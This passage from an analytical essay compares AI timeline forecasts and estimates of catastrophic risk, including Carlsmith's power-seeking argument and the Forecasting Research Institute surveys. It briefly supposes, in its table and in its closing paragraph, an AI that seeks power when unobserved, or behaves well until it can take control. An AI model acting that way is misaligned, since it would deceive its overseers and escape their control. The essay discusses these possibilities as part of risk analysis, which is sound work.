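Kokotajlo also extrapolated time horizons and company revenue, and is somewhat more confident because all three methods gave nearly the same date. However, he chose the inputs for all three. The group says its members tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, but might have favoured their existing views without noticing. The methods may therefore agree partly because they share his guesses, just as climate models may agree partly because they treat clouds the same way.

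The same update contains the clearest change of definition. The group's forecasts now assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. Its earlier documents had implied that the forecasts allowed for such delays, although some members had been assuming otherwise. Hansen's 1988 forecasts were conditional too, but others could later compare his scenarios with measured greenhouse gas levels. No one can measure how fast AI would have advanced without a regulation. The group could guard against excuses for missed forecasts by stating in advance which events would count as a slowdown and how many months of delay it would attribute to each.

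The AI Futures Project publicly grades its own predictions. In August it judged that events were moving at 70 to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*, up from about 65% in April, though it had dropped some older predictions from the comparison. It admits that China has not merged its AI projects as predicted in the scenario.

### A panel that expects AGI around 2050

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts and "superforecasters", people with strong forecasting records. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median AGI date of 2050 among the experts and 2047 among the superforecasters. These dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert considers 80% likely. Without that assumption, the experts give AGI even odds of arriving by roughly 2057.

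Different definitions of AGI don't obviously explain the gap of two decades or more between the panel's forecast and Kokotajlo's. The panel's AGI has to outperform a 90th-percentile professional at most tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, while Kokotajlo's has to match the top experts. However, the panel also limits the cost, and it forecasts when most panellists will agree that AGI exists, which could be later than when AGI arrives.

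The experts expected the best 80% horizon to rise from 1.5 hours in April 2026 to 3.4 hours by the end of the year, which implies a doubling time of about seven months. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos to its results, with an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours. This counts against the panel's view of near-term progress in software, but is weaker evidence about when AI will match professionals in law or management.

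### Probabilities of catastrophe

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022) assigns a probability to each of the six premises in its argument and arrives at about 5% for an existential catastrophe by 2070. In May 2022, Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%. He had already called his views "rough, unstable" when he announced the work in *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (Carlsmith, 2021).

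The note gives no reason for the increase, so readers can't tell whether new evidence required it. A small increase in the probability of each premise would have been enough. Six premises at 60% each multiply to 4.7%, and six at 70% multiply to 11.8%. Small errors compound in a similar way in the soot formula.

Lifland objects in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* that splitting the argument into steps needed for a catastrophe, as Carlsmith does, may bias people towards low numbers. One could also list the steps needed for lasting safety. If safety needs six things that each have a 90% chance, the chance of getting all six is 53%. Both calculations are valid, but they can give very different results because people find it hard to assign consistent probabilities to long chains of events.

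In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argued that governments should ignore these probabilities. A forecaster can justify a probability with past cases, a reliable theory or a good record. There are no past cases of AI causing human extinction and no theory that yields its probability. A good record on ordinary questions doesn't help much either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster who is perfect except that she never gives a probability below 1%. By one standard scoring method, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show that she was worse than a perfect forecaster.

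They accept estimates for asteroid impacts, because astronomers can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts to large ones, and physicists can use data from nuclear tests to work out how much dust would darken the sky and ruin harvests. A physical system isn't enough by itself to estimate a risk. For nuclear winter, for example, nobody has derived a probability for the amount of soot.

Their argument against treating 5% or 10% as a measurement is convincing, but it doesn't show that the risk is small. They also claim that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, which is itself a judgement about the size of that risk under different policies. They would trust superforecasters over AI experts if they had to choose, but both groups have badly underestimated AI progress before. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) reports that in a 2022 tournament, superforecasters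 gave a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, to the gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad that AI systems achieved in July 2025.

The Forecasting Research Institute's newer survey, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), separates the speed of AI progress from the danger, much as climate scientists separate emissions from the climate's response. The median expert gives a 2% chance under slow progress, and 10% under rapid progress, that an AI catastrophe by 2100 will kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The 10% figure and Carlsmith's similar estimate don't confirm each other, because they cover different outcomes. Carlsmith was estimating the chance that humans permanently lose control by 2070, which need not kill anyone, while the survey's figure covers deaths from any AI-related catastrophe.

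### Results that would count against each view

A single late arrival can't refute a median, since the forecaster expects to be early half the time. Intermediate results are more useful:

| View | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|
| METR's horizon for a model | New long tasks, timed with real people, give a figure outside the published margin of error |
| Kokotajlo's automated coder by about mid-2028 | Trials in mid-2027 find an uplift below 3, when his August inputs imply about 5 |
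| Lifland's automated coder by about mid-2030 | An automated coder in 2027, or uplift that stops growing for several years |
| The panel's AGI around 2050 | AI that matches strong professionals in many fields besides software by 2030 |
| Carlsmith's risk above 10% | Much more capable systems regularly pass up chances to gain power, even when they can't tell that anyone is testing them |
| Narayanan and Kapoor's case against using probabilities | Forecasts based on small AI disasters correctly predict how often larger ones happen |

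Evidence for the last row could start to accumulate soon. The panel's median expert gives a 62% chance that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and the answers imply about 16% by 2031. With enough of these events, researchers could plot their frequency against their size, as astronomers do for asteroids. The plot would be most useful for accidents and misuse. It could badly mislead researchers about a system that behaved well until it could take control, because it would have caused none of the smaller disasters.
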